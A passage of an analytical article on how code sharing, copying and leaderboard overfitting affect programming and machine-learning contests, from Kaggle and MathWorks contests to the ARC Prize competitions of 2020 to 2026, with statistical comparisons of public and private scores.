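Publishing only after the deadline might preserve some of that variety, since teams would work separately for months, rather like the pairs in the remedy game, before seeing each other's code. The mixed TopCoder group's results are somewhat encouraging, because it tried nearly as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score of the three groups. But its best program scored well below the open group's.

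### Copied answers, large prizes and AI coding tools

*Analytical reasoning task reveals limits of social learning in networks* (Rahwan, Krasnoshtan and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people learn to reason better from seeing others' answers. The researchers gave 100 young adults a series of problems, with several chances to answer each. According to the University of Oregon's *Brain Drain*, social learning did not make participants more analytical. Copying a correct answer is therefore poor evidence that someone could have worked it out. Unlike a copied answer, a forked notebook should also work on new puzzles, but its score is equally poor evidence of the submitter's own ability.

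These experiments can show that sharing changes effort, variety and the best result, but none tested whether a higher score on a small hidden test like ARC's reflects real progress that would hold up on new puzzles. In the remedy game, a fixed formula determined each score, so there was no hidden sample to overfit. Brackbill and Centola knew the best possible model for each problem and could measure how close every group came to it, which ARC's organizers cannot do.

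The stakes were also small. First place in the TopCoder contest paid at most $500 a week, and Brackbill and Centola's participants could earn up to $10. A million-dollar prize might make teams much more secretive, or keep them working hard even if they had to share it.

AI coding tools could likewise increase or reduce copying. An entrant who can have an AI agent read, modify and combine published notebooks overnight has more to gain from other people's code than the TopCoder entrants did. But the same agent also makes it easier to build an unusual solver from scratch, which weakens one of the main reasons for copying.

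## How copying and overfitting look across many past contests

Experiments can isolate the effect of sharing, but only in small or short contests. Kaggle and other platforms have records of thousands of entrants who worked for weeks or months, often for large prizes. These records are weaker evidence about causes than experiments, but they show how much people copy when free to choose and whether scores drop on test items for which entrants got no feedback.

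### From one notebook to hundreds of entries

Copying became much easier on Kaggle in April 2015, when the platform began letting entrants run code on its servers and share it publicly. In *To Share, or Not to Share?*, Tausczik and Wang (2017) found that people mostly published complete solutions, code for exploring the data, and tools that made other code easier to write. Complete solutions create a public baseline. In a contest to predict where Chicago's mosquitoes would test positive for West Nile virus, one entrant published a working solution titled "Beating the Benchmark ;) (0.71+)". Anyone could fork it, run it and submit the result.

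Most edits to such notebooks kept the main algorithm and only removed a few input variables or tuned a setting. Entrants can also blend several notebooks. In a classic Kaggle contest they upload predictions, so they can average the output of five published notebooks without understanding any of them. Blending is harder in the ARC contests because the submitted notebook must contain every solver and run them all within the time limit. The answers are also colored grids, which can't be meaningfully averaged, so the blend needs a rule for choosing between them.

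Ensembles seem to gain more from new models than from new weights. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the version histories of 4,465 public notebooks from 134 Kaggle contests. When people added or replaced a model in an ensemble, their next version was 6.4 percentage points more likely to improve. When they only changed the weights, it was 5.8 points less likely to improve. These are correlations, but they suggest that repeatedly reweighting the same published notebooks is a poor use of submissions. In 78% of its ensemble edits, OpenAI's coding agent Codex reweighted a set of models that it never expanded. It was running on a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, so stronger agents may behave differently.

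Copying can also spread an invalid result. In a fast.ai forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, an entrant described a public notebook that blended earlier submissions and scored a correlation (not an accuracy, despite the title) of about 0.95, the highest public score at the time. The entrant's own scores had not exceeded 0.07, while 260 people were above 0.90. The organizers had already thrown out all submissions once and issued new data because of malpractice, and the entrant guessed that people were again using information from the future. After the organizers stepped in, the top score was about 0.16. It is unclear from the post how many of the 260 used the blended notebook, but anyone who did would have inherited any flaws in the submissions it combined.

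Even a legitimate notebook can lower the rank of teams that did their own work. Suppose a team is in 100th place when 300 lower-ranked teams fork a notebook that scores slightly higher. The team drops to 400th, although its program is as good as before. Under the formula Kaggle used at the time of Tausczik and Wang's study, ranking points were proportional to rank^(−0.75), so the team would lose about 65% of its points. If the notebook appears shortly before the deadline, the team has few submissions left to improve its score.

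Tausczik and Wang quote a Kaggle user who summarized a common complaint about published scripts: "they allow people to achieve high leaderboard positions with very little effort". Another user sympathized with people frustrated at being overtaken by "script chasers", entrants who submit shared code without changing it.

The number of copied entries is hard to estimate. Of the notebook histories that Yan and colleagues studied, 8.2% began as a recorded fork, and 23.7% contained at least one version nearly identical to code in another notebook. In a subset of 430, only 3.3% were near-duplicates throughout. But the researchers kept only notebooks with at least five versions over three or more days, which excludes anyone who forked a notebook and submitted it once. They also saw only public notebooks, and a person who copies one can keep the copy private. *On the Relation between Code Quality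 and Machine Learning Performance* (2026) leaves beginner contests out of its sample because they contain so many nearly identical notebooks based on tutorials.

### Why entrants publish, and who benefits

Publishing a strong notebook helps rivals, but it can also raise the author's standing on Kaggle. *KGTorrent* (2021), a study of Kaggle notebooks, reports that the site tracks expertise separately in competitions, notebooks, datasets and discussion. Users vote on notebooks, and popular ones receive medals that count toward the author's tier, the highest of which is Grandmaster. Someone with little chance of winning a contest may therefore gain more from publishing a popular notebook than from keeping it secret and finishing, say, 60th.

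Tausczik and Wang's data fit this explanation. They studied 25 contests from 2015 and 2016 and found that about 10% of participants shared code. Entrants who were doing well halfway through were the most likely to share in the second half. About 8% of those between the 80th and 90th percentiles did so, compared with about 4% of the top 0.5%. The published code probably came mostly from good entrants rather than the leaders.

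Leaders who do share may hold back the important parts. Cheng and Zachry interviewed 14 Kaggle participants for *Building Community Knowledge In Online Competitions* (2020). *Eliciting Best Practices for Collaboration with Computational Notebooks* (2022) reports their finding that experts tend to share only partial, high-level solutions during a contest and generally lack the time and will to expand them afterwards. ARC Prize addresses the second problem by making publication a condition of winning.

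Prize size, which ranged from $250 to $100,000, had no clear relationship with how many people shared. This is weak evidence against the worry that big prizes make everyone secretive, because the sample was only 25 contests and most entrants have no realistic chance of winning. People shared more in shorter contests. Contests that limited team size had about 100 more public forks than others of similar popularity, perhaps because entrants who couldn't join a large team relied more on public code.

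People who shared code finished with about 26% more contest points than others who were doing equally well at the halfway mark. Sharing may have helped them, for instance by attracting corrections and suggestions, but they may also have been more motivated to begin with.

For the contest as a whole, Tausczik and Wang found no link between the proportion of participants who shared code and how much the top score improved in the second half. This seems to conflict with the TopCoder experiment, in which open code produced the best program. Tausczik and Wang suggest that Kaggle's best code stayed hidden, whereas the experiment revealed every submission automatically. Their estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect. Their model predicts that the top score would improve by 17 points less if the proportion who shared were 10 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval runs from 79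 points less to 46 points more.

*Does Exposure to Shared Solutions Lead to Better Outcomes?* (Hou, Chen and Gu, 2021) studied people who saw shared solutions on Kaggle. Exposure gave new teams a head start and improved their later submissions, with smaller benefits for more skilled teams. For the contest's sponsor, it both helped and hurt the best result. A rising median score on a leaderboard may therefore mostly reflect newcomers finding the public notebooks.

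### Fourteen years of open MATLAB contests

The best long-term record of copying comes from contests run by MathWorks, which makes the programming language MATLAB. Ned Gulley, who worked there, described them in *In Praise of Tweaking* (2004) as a way to explore what would persuade competitors to share useful code. As soon as the system scored an entry, everyone could see its code, score and author. The winner typically received something like a T-shirt, so people competed mainly for reputation.

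*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 47,967 entries to 19 of these contests, held between 1998 and 2012. Each lasted about a week and attracted 120 participants on average. The problems included peg solitaire, protein folding and planning freight routes. All were too hard to solve exactly in the time available, so there was usually room for improvement. The score depended mainly on the quality of the answers and the program's speed, with a smaller penalty for complicated code.

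To measure copying, the researchers counted the lines that two programs had in common:

similarity = 2 × (number of shared lines) / (total lines in both programs)

If a 150-line program contains all of a 100-line program, the similarity is 200/250, or 0.8. The measure ignores line order, spacing and capitalization. It works because people choose their own variable names, so two long programs rarely match by accident. Entries from different contests shared an average of 8 lines, compared with 200 for entries from the same contest. But the method can miss copying if someone renames all the variables.

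Copying was nearly universal. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries, and half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the leading program. The final winner's score was still 40 times better, on average, than the first entry's.

Miu and colleagues distinguish tweaks, which make small changes to the leading program, from leaps, which differ greatly from it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among entries that took the lead. A tweak was therefore roughly five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. But the leaps that did so improved the score about 11 times as much, on average, as the successful tweaks. Multiplying frequency by average improvement suggests that tweaks produced around three-fifths of the total improvement and leaps the rest.

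Entrants' programs grew more alike as a contest went on. The researchers divided each contest into 100 consecutive batches of entries and counted the distinct lines of code in each batch, as a share of all lines submitted in the contest. This measure of diversity fell by about 14% with each additional tenth of the entries, or by roughly three-quarters over a whole contest. It could fall even if people were trying different ideas within one shared program, because it only counts lines of code. The researchers also warn that groups did not necessarily converge on the best approach. A new idea had to compete with a program that dozens of people had already improved, and entrants could easily abandon it before it had received as much work.

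Entries near the top contained code first written by 19 different people on average, although each author usually copied from only two or three recent entries.

*Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020), a second study of these contests, found that participants whose entries always closely resembled the leader's rarely took the lead, and neither did those whose entries always differed greatly from it. The most successful participants submitted some of both kinds. Part of this pattern may reflect effort. People who took the lead at some point submitted about ten times as many entries as those who never did, and someone who submits only once cannot show variety. The study's main statistical model did not account for the number of entries.

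They also found that people copied more from entrants who had led before, even after accounting for the entry's score. On Kaggle, by contrast, Tausczik and Wang found that community votes predicted whether others would fork a notebook, but the author's ranking did not. The two results may be compatible, because users may vote for a notebook partly because of its author's reputation. Kaggle users were also less likely to fork code that looked unlike earlier notebooks, which is another reason for entries to become alike.

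In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) used a language model to list the technologies mentioned in 4,419 write-ups of Kaggle solutions, mostly by top teams, and found that the variety grew from year to year. But their data covers many contests on different subjects, while the MATLAB study tracked diversity within each contest. Also, two teams that mention different tools may have started from the same notebook.

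Miu and colleagues measured progress by the contests' own scores. They did not test whether winning programs worked as well on new problems, so some of the many tiny improvements may have helped only on the organizers' test cases. Researchers can check for this on Kaggle by comparing its two leaderboards.

### Public and private scores in 120 contests

Entrants get feedback only from the public part of a test, so adaptive overfitting should raise public scores more than private ones. Roelofs and colleagues used this gap to look for overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests. All were classification contests, in which programs sort items into categories or rank them, and each had at least 1,000 submissions. Accuracy was the score in 34 of the contests, and the other 86 used one of four other measures.

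When each submission's private score is plotted against its public score, the two rise together in nearly every contest scored on accuracy, including one with 35,247 submissions. If entrants had mainly been overfitting, private scores would have leveled off while public scores kept rising. The results were similar under other scoring methods, although the data needed to calculate error margins for those was not available.

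The top 10% of submissions have had the most opportunity to adapt to the test. In two of the four largest accuracy contests, their public and private scores differed systematically by about one percentage point. In a contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy from Allstate, the public scores were higher than the private ones. In a speech recognition contest, they were lower, which overfitting cannot explain.

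Roelofs and colleagues used a null model to calculate how large a gap chance could produce without any overfitting. The model takes a submission with a fixed number of mistakes on the whole test and divides the test items at random into a public and a private part of the actual sizes. The p-value is the probability that such a division produces a gap at least as large as the real one. Without overfitting, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

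Most of the four contests had more small p-values than chance alone would produce. The top 10% of submissions had the smallest, followed by all submissions, and then by each team's first submission. Adapting to the public test would produce this order. But the Allstate contest had almost 200,000 test items, so even a tiny gap between public and private scores was statistically significant. The results suggest that some overfitting occurred but rarely did much damage.

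The null model also treats each submission as if it had its own random division of the test, but all submissions to a contest share one, so similar programs will have similar gaps. The researchers suspect that this explains sudden jumps in their p-value curves, since many entrants use the same standard software. Forks would have the same effect. A thousand copies of a notebook with an unusual gap would produce a thousand small p-values from what is effectively one observation.

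The researchers measured changes in scores rather than the shake-up in ranks because harmless noise can move a team hundreds of places when hundreds of entries are within a fraction of a point of one another. A large shake-up in a contest with many forks may therefore be weak evidence of overfitting.

### Small tests and uneven splits

In most contests, the gap between public and private accuracy, averaged over all submissions, was within two points in either direction. Five of the 34 accuracy contests had larger gaps, with public scores too high. Roelofs and colleagues traced two of these gaps to test sets that had not been divided at random. One contest used brain recordings from only seven people and divided them by person. In the other, the organizers put separate stretches of a moving robot's measurements into the public and private sets.

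The other three contests had very small tests, with 300 to 500 items in total. Unusually large gaps were more common in contests with small tests. Of the 32 accuracy contests with sizes listed in the paper's appendix, five had fewer than 1,000 test items, and three of those five had unusually large gaps. Only two of the 27 contests with bigger tests had such gaps, and both had the uneven splits.

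Contests with other scoring methods had further problems. In some, entrants knew which items were public. In a malware detection contest, the private set contained extreme cases that were missing from the public one. The problem in a cancer contest was contamination rather than adaptive overfitting. A team found the test data and its answers on a public website, so the organizers had to release a second test.

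Roelofs and colleagues do not count the five accuracy contests as examples of adaptive overfitting. One good reason is that the gap shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should have been worst. But the three of these contests with small tests most resemble an ARC contest. The researchers suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, while the ARC-AGI-2 contests have 240 tasks across both leaderboards.

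### Would the same check work on ARC?

Under the null model, chance alone produces larger gaps between public and private scores when a test has few tasks. For tests of different sizes, the last column below gives the standard deviation of that gap for a program that solves a quarter of all items.

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Chance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate purchase prediction | 59,657 | 139,199 | 0.2 |
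| TensorFlow speech recognition | 3,171 | 155,365 | 0.8 |
| 2019 1st ML month with KaKR | 209 | 209 | 4.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 120 | 5.6 |

A one-point gap would be easy to detect on the Allstate test, but on ARC-AGI-2 a single program's gap would have to exceed about 12 points, half the winning 2025 score of 24%, to be statistically significant. An ARC contest could therefore have several points of overfitting, far more than Roelofs and colleagues typically found, and still pass their statistical test.

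Thousands of submissions wouldn't help much, because they are all scored on the same 240 tasks. If the private tasks happen to be harder for the leading notebook, they will be harder for all its forks too. New sets of tasks would help, but if entrants overfitted by three points in every contest, it would take about 14 contests with new tasks for the average gap to equal two standard errors.

Comparing each edited notebook with its parent would work better. The two solve mostly the same tasks, so the gaps between their public and private scores should be similar. If an edit changes the outcome on 10 of the 240 tasks, chance alone would typically change the gap by about 2.6 points, less than half the uncertainty for a single program. Kaggle calculates both scores for every submission, so the organizers could check whether the gap grows steadily as people build on one another's forks.

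It is unclear whether ARC entrants are likely to overfit more or less than those in the 120 contests. The hidden puzzles and single overall score make the test harder to exploit, but solving one task by luck raises that score by almost a point, which makes luck easier to mistake for progress. The reassuring results from large tests don't show which effect is stronger.

### Score gaps in more recent contests

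Bönisch and Losaria extended the comparison to Kaggle contests through mid-2025, in work they did for a Kaggle hackathon. For each contest, they averaged this quantity over all participants:

|public score − private score| / (highest public score − lowest public score)

They found that the average discrepancy was generally between 5% and 10%, and concluded that Kaggle entrants usually build models that work well on new data. These are percentages of the range of scores, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracy gaps in the earlier study. If public scores run from 20% to 80%, a 5% discrepancy means three percentage points. A single very low score can also make the discrepancy look smaller by widening the range.

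Because the formula ignores the direction of the gap, noise always increases the discrepancy. An ARC program that solves a quarter of all tasks would have an average gap of about 4.5 points by chance alone. If public scores ranged from 0% to 30%, that would be a discrepancy of 15%. A discrepancy near 15% in a real ARC contest would therefore not suggest overfitting, and a smaller one would not be strong evidence of good generalization.

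A few contests had much larger gaps between public and private scores. In one run by the trading firm Optiver, entrants predicted the closing prices of hundreds of stocks. Public scores became almost perfect, but private scores, based on market data from after the deadline, improved only slightly. A contest on brain tumors had about 310 samples, and its scores were barely distinguishable from random guessing.

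The M5 contest on forecasting Walmart sales shows how hard it can be to explain a gap between public and final scores. Many top teams multiplied their forecasts by a number such as 1.02 or 1.05, which improved their public scores. They expected sales to grow in June, as they had in the previous five years, but in June 2016 they didn't. Some teams in the public top 100 fell far down the ranking, while some teams that hadn't used a multiplier rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Bönisch and Losaria treat this as a lesson about tuning to the leaderboard. But five years of sales data also supported the multiplier, so it may partly have been a sensible forecast that turned out wrong. A multiplier is also easy to copy, and the score records don't show how many teams came up with it themselves.

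### What the records cannot separate

Copying is hard to identify in most of this evidence. Similar notebooks may mean that one person copied another, or that both started from the official template. Tausczik and Wang could not tell who had read a published notebook, and Kaggle's records rarely showed when someone had submitted one unchanged. Work that people do on their own computers leaves no public trace.

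These studies also don't show whether forking increases or reduces overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues sampled contests from 2010 to 2019, before and after Kaggle introduced code sharing, but did not compare the two periods. Such a comparison would not by itself isolate the effect of code sharing, because Kaggle's users, tools and types of contests also changed over those years.

A small gap between public and private scores is also evidence only about adaptive overfitting. Leaderboard erosion and methods tuned to one family of tasks can occur without creating a gap. If both test sets leaked, both scores would rise and the gap could stay close to zero.

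## The ARC contests from 2020 to 2025

From 2020 to 2024, the organizers of four ARC contests scored entrants on the same 100 private tasks, and the best score rose from about 20% to 55.5%. Entrants also published solvers during those years, so newcomers had more and more working code to start from. The rise could reflect better methods, accumulated code, or a test made less reliable by reuse. In 2025 the organizers switched to new tasks and withheld the scores that decided the winners until the end, so for the first time each leading team had two scores that could be compared.

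### What 913 teams solved in 2020

The first contest ran on Kaggle with $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner, known as icecuber, solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute-force program search. Icecuber wrote 42 grid-transforming functions by hand and derived 142 from them, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. The program applied these functions to the input grids in many combinations, then stacked some of the resulting grids to produce candidate answers.

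Chollet and colleagues report that, in a later analysis of all that year's submissions, 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team. A single program could not have scored 49% just by combining those submissions, because it would also have needed a way to choose which of hundreds of answers to submit for each task.

The 49% is more informative about the test than about the entrants. A search program can only find rules that its functions can express, so each team had in effect guessed what kinds of rules the hidden tasks would use. Together, their guesses covered about half of a test that is meant to be impossible to prepare for. ARC Prize (2024) says all of these solutions used some variant of brute-force search and concludes that a large fraction of the tasks provide little evidence about general intelligence.

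A score below 49% on these 100 tasks is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond search with well-chosen functions. A later program that scored 40% may have worked differently, but its score alone can't show that. The pooled figure may also include tasks that someone solved with the wrong rule, though probably few, since an output grid has to match exactly.

The pooled figure also reflects how varied the entries were. Icecuber solved about 20 of the 100 tasks, so other teams must have solved about 29 that icecuber missed. If most teams had forked the winning program, the best score might have been the same, but the pooled figure would have been much closer to 20%.

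### The ARCathons and the code that outlived them

Lab42, a nonprofit AI lab in Davos, worked with Chollet to run the next two contests, the ARCathons of 2022 and 2023, each with $100,000 in prizes. Brute-force search still dominated, and by early 2024 the best score on the private tasks was only 33% or 34%. Over the same period, AI companies scaled up their basic language models by a factor of more than 10,000.

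Some work published in these years remained useful for a long time. Michael Hodel, an ARCathon participant, wrote a generator that can produce up to 10,000 new examples for each public training task, and the 2024 winners were still training on Hodel's data in 2025. Icecuber's public solver stayed useful even longer. It was four years old when Guillermo Barbadillo, who took second place in 2024, combined it with a small language model and raised the score from 33% to 40%. The solver thus added about seven points, although either score may have been the best of several runs.

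### The live leaderboard of 2024

The ARC Prize Foundation organized its first contest in 2024 and offered more than $1 million in prizes. The contest drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, and the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. Most of the improvement came from language models that used test-time training.

The live leaderboard used the same private tasks that decided the prizes. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* describes the Kaggle ranking as based on the private evaluation set and lists the progress prizes and the grand prize under it. Entrants could therefore use the deciding score to repeatedly revise their programs, so the final ranking did not check for overfitting.

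Chollet and colleagues list the reuse of the same 100 hidden tasks among the main flaws of ARC-AGI-1. They say entrants learn little from one score but can infer, even unintentionally, what the tasks are like by comparing thousands of scores with the changes they made. Programs could then become tuned to the peculiarities of those tasks.

The estimate that entrants had seen about 10,000 scores looks low, since ARC Prize counted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone. Some of those may have crashed without producing a score, but there were also three earlier contests. ARC Prize's announcement gives the number only as "on the order of 10,000". The organizers did try to slow the feedback. ARC Prize's *community newsletter 2* announced a change to the daily submission limit during the contest, meant to encourage "thoughtful iterations".

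### Did the 2024 scores hold up on other tasks?

The organizers also tested some of the programs on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which the Kaggle leaderboard had not used, and on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's o3, a commercial model, is a useful comparison because it never ran on the private tasks.

| Program | ARC-AGI-1, private | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020) | about 20% | 17.0% | 1.6% |
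| The ARChitects (2024) | 53.5% | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3 (medium) | not tested | 53.0% | 3.0% |

The ARChitects' program scored 2.5 points higher on the semi-private tasks than on the private ones, whereas a program tuned mostly to the private tasks should have scored lower. This is reassuring, but each set has only 100 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, and the result is compatible with up to 11 points of overfitting. Even then, nearly half of the rise from 33% to 53.5% would remain. The comparison also assumes that the two sets were equally hard, and ARC Prize had anecdotal evidence that they were not.

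The ARChitects' fall to 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence about the effect of reusing the old tasks, although it looks much worse. O3 fell just as far without ever receiving a score on those tasks. The new tasks are harder and often combine several rules, which is enough to explain why both systems failed. Chollet and colleagues generally treat scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise, so the last column doesn't show which of the three is best.

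The ARChitects' private score also exceeds the pooled 49% from 2020, so they must have solved at least four or five private tasks that no team solved that year. We can't tell from the two totals alone whether they solved many more.

### MindsAI keeps its code

MindsAI had the highest score of 2024, at 55.5%, but kept its code private. The ARChitects scored 53.5%, published theirs, and won the $25,000 first prize.

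The two-point difference is poor evidence that MindsAI had the better program. If the two programs had different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the lead would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The ARChitects' late submission scored 56.5%, which would have put them ahead.

Entries closed on November 10, and teams had until November 24 to publish their code, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024). MindsAI had two weeks to decide whether to publish, already knowing its score and the prize. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their plans to work on ARC-AGI. It cited MindsAI's decision as evidence that paying people to publish was "not quite compatible with these types of teams". A company that hopes to build a business on its method may value secrecy at far more than $25,000.

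The publication rule introduced in 2025 stops a team from withdrawing after learning that it has won, but it does not remove that motive. MindsAI published its code that year and won $5,000 for third place.

It is hard to say how much other entrants lost in the meantime. All the top teams in 2024 used some form of test-time adaptation, so MindsAI's general approach was already known. But rivals could not run its program or examine its details, and when the 2025 contest opened, they built on the ARChitects' code.

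### From the ARChitects to NVARC

The ARChitects' 2024 program scored 2.5% when the organizers tested it on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. In April 2025, a copy lightly modified by Barbadillo scored 11.94% on the same tasks, which made Barbadillo the first entrant above 10%. According to *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025), the changes were to train the model separately on each task instead of on a group of tasks, make the code run efficiently on four processors, and tune its settings.

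Barbadillo then spent six months on a different approach, in which a model writes small programs to solve each task and trains on its failed programs by treating each one as the correct solution to some other puzzle. This raised the share of ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks the model solved from 23.3% to 28.3%, but it solved none of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The modified copy from April remained Barbadillo's best entry. Barbadillo believes that further work on the published method would have brought a higher rank, but preferred an approach that might eventually solve the whole benchmark.

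The ARChitects improved their own program too. They also switched to training on one task at a time. They made the search for answers 4.7 times faster, which left time to consider less likely answers and to check each candidate on 32 transformed versions of the puzzle instead of 8. This version scored 16.94% on August 11.

By then they had begun to doubt the method. Their model wrote each grid in a fixed order and couldn't go back to correct an early mistake, which made puzzles that depend on the whole grid especially difficult. They built a second system around a diffusion model, which fills in the entire grid and then revises it repeatedly. This system scored 21.67% on the public leaderboard and became their final entry.

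NVARC, the team that beat the ARChitects, had kept the older method. Its members were Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA. *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, the code for their entry, lists an improved version of the ARChitects' 2024 solution as one of three main components. Another was a pipeline that produced 103,000 synthetic puzzles, which the team expanded to 3.2 million by making altered copies.

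The remaining component was an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that repeatedly revises its answer. Another researcher, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, had published the original model in October 2025, only weeks before the contest closed on November 3. NVARC's winning entry, which combined this component with a rival's code from the previous year, scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard.

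The scores along this line were 2.5%, 11.94%, 16.94% and 27.64%, all on the same 120 semi-private tasks. NVARC's contribution appears to be about 25 points compared with the ARChitects' original program, but about 16 points compared with Barbadillo's modified copy. The larger figure is probably too high, because nobody had adapted the original program to the new tasks or to the faster hardware of 2025.

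The company Giotto.ai had a strong entry that did not descend from the ARChitects' code. It reached 27.08% with a much smaller model of its own, though its way of ranking candidate answers was largely inspired by the ARChitects' published method. Jumps on the leaderboard can be misleading. One of Giotto.ai's gains, from 7.08% to 12.08%, came after the team noticed that its program had been working on only half of the hidden tasks.

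### Public and private scores in 2025

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. An archived ARC Prize leaderboard lists the ARChitects at 16.94% on the public tasks, close to their private score of 16.53%, but the two scores came from different systems. The older model scored 16.94% in August, while ARC Prize attributes the 16.53% to the diffusion model. That model's best public score was 21.67%, so its score dropped 5.1 points on the private tasks.

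The table below uses the best public score for the system each team appears to have entered. The last column gives the typical score gap that chance would produce between two random sets of 120 tasks.

| Team | Public | Private | Drop (points) | Chance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
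| Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 | 3.7 |

None of these pairs of scores is confirmed to come from a single submission. Barbadillo's scores probably come from one submission or from closely related ones, because nothing Barbadillo tried after April scored higher. ARC Prize (2025) gives both of MindsAI's scores in the same announcement but doesn't say whether one run produced them. For NVARC, NVIDIA reported 27.64% as the public score, but another version of its announcement lists the private score, 24.03%, as the public one.

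The table also leaves out teams with only one available score. Giotto.ai was first on the archived leaderboard but is not among the prizewinners, and ARC Prize did not explain why in its announcement. Lonnie, who finished fourth with a private score of 6.67%, does not appear in the archived top five. The table may understate the typical drop among the public leaders because it includes only prizewinners, and a team whose score fell sharply on the private tasks would not have won a prize.

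### Why the scores fell

Chance could explain any one of these drops. Barbadillo's drop is the largest relative to the typical chance gap, at about one and a half times its size. But all four scores fell, by an average of 4.2 points. If the four gaps were independent, chance would produce an average gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

The gaps are not independent, though, because all four programs faced the same two sets of tasks and used related methods. If the private set contained more puzzles that defeat test-time training, all four scores would fall together. In the extreme case where the gaps always move together, chance would produce an average change this large about 37% of the time. The true figure is probably between that and the figure for independent gaps.

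Picking the best of several runs would also have inflated the public scores. The average team submitted about ten entries. With the run-to-run spread that Nguyen and Trinh measured, the best of ten identical runs would score about 3 points above their average. This effect could account for most of the average drop if these teams each made about ten comparable runs.

That condition may not hold for every team. The ARChitects submitted their diffusion system only 17 times while still changing it, so they had fewer comparable runs to choose from. Barbadillo's public score may reflect more selection, since tuning settings usually means keeping whichever version scores best.

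The private set may also have been harder for programs than the semi-private set, even though the organizers matched the two on human accuracy. Chollet and colleagues preferred to put newly written tasks into these sets. If more of the new tasks went into the private set than the semi-private one, the private set may have been less like the tasks teams had trained on.

Kaggle's records could help separate these explanations, because a team's first submission involves no selection among runs and no tuning to the leaderboard. If first submissions also scored about four points lower on the private tasks, the private set was probably harder for programs. If they scored about the same on both sets, selection and overfitting would be the better explanation.

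The ARChitects suspected some overfitting, though not to the leaderboard. Their model solved about 30.5% of the public evaluation tasks when given the size of the output grid, and a second model predicted that size correctly 85% of the time, so they expected to score about 26%. They scored 21.67% on the semi-private tasks and then 16.53% on the private ones. Overfitting could explain why the scores fell as the team's exposure to the tasks decreased. But each drop is small enough to be chance, and 17 submissions would have given them little opportunity to tune the system to the semi-private tasks.

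Chance and the selection of lucky runs are enough to explain the 2025 drops, though the drops could include several points of overfitting. Despite the drops, the four teams in the table finished in the same order on the private tasks as on the public ones, with Lonnie between MindsAI and Barbadillo. Lonnie beat Barbadillo by only 0.14 points, but fourth and fifth place both paid $5,000.

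## The ARC Prize of 2026

In 2025, the leading teams had to adapt code written for older, easier puzzles. When the 2026 contest opened on March 25, the program that had just won on the current puzzles was already public. ARC Prize offered $2 million across three tracks, for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the ARC-AGI-3 games and papers, and set a November 2 deadline for programs. It also paid entrants on the games track to publish their code during the contest.

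### Prizes for publishing mid-contest

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* set two milestones, on June 30 and September 30. At each one, the three best entrants who had open-sourced their solutions by the deadline would receive $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500. Rivals had four months to use code released by the June deadline and about a month to use code released by the September one.

The milestone prizes totaled $75,000, the same as the track's final prizes for rank, which included $40,000 for first place. A team could therefore earn a good part of what it might win in November by releasing its code publicly in June. But the track also had a $700,000 grand prize for the first agent to score 100%, so a team that thought it could reach that score had a strong reason to skip the milestones and keep its work private.

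Tufa Labs won the first milestone with an agent called The Duck. It runs an open language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which plays each game by writing and running short Python programs. The agent deletes its oldest messages so that a long game doesn't fill the model's memory. The team reported that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and that the gains came from better base models and letting the model see images. ARC Prize called The Duck a "spiritual successor" to StochasticGoose, an earlier Tufa Labs agent that won a 30-day preview contest in 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* links to StochasticGoose's code.

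Reki took second place, and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad took third. Theirs are the two similar agents that started from the official template. On each turn, the agents show Gemma-4-31B pictures of the recent frames and ask for the next moves in a fixed format. They also keep a running summary of what the model has learned. Both entrants replaced the template's original model, GPT-OSS-120B, with Gemma. They could have done so independently, so the shared change doesn't prove that one copied the other.

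All three agents were still very weak. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists scores on the hidden games of 1.21 out of 100 for The Duck and 0.87 for Reki. Later levels count for more, and wasted moves reduce the score sharply. In a game with seven levels, an agent that finishes only the first level, as efficiently as a person, earns about 3.6% of that game's points. If these scores came from the 55 games that Kaggle uses for the public leaderboard, The Duck's score was equivalent to finishing about 19 such first levels, and its lead over Reki to about five.

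### Building on open agents

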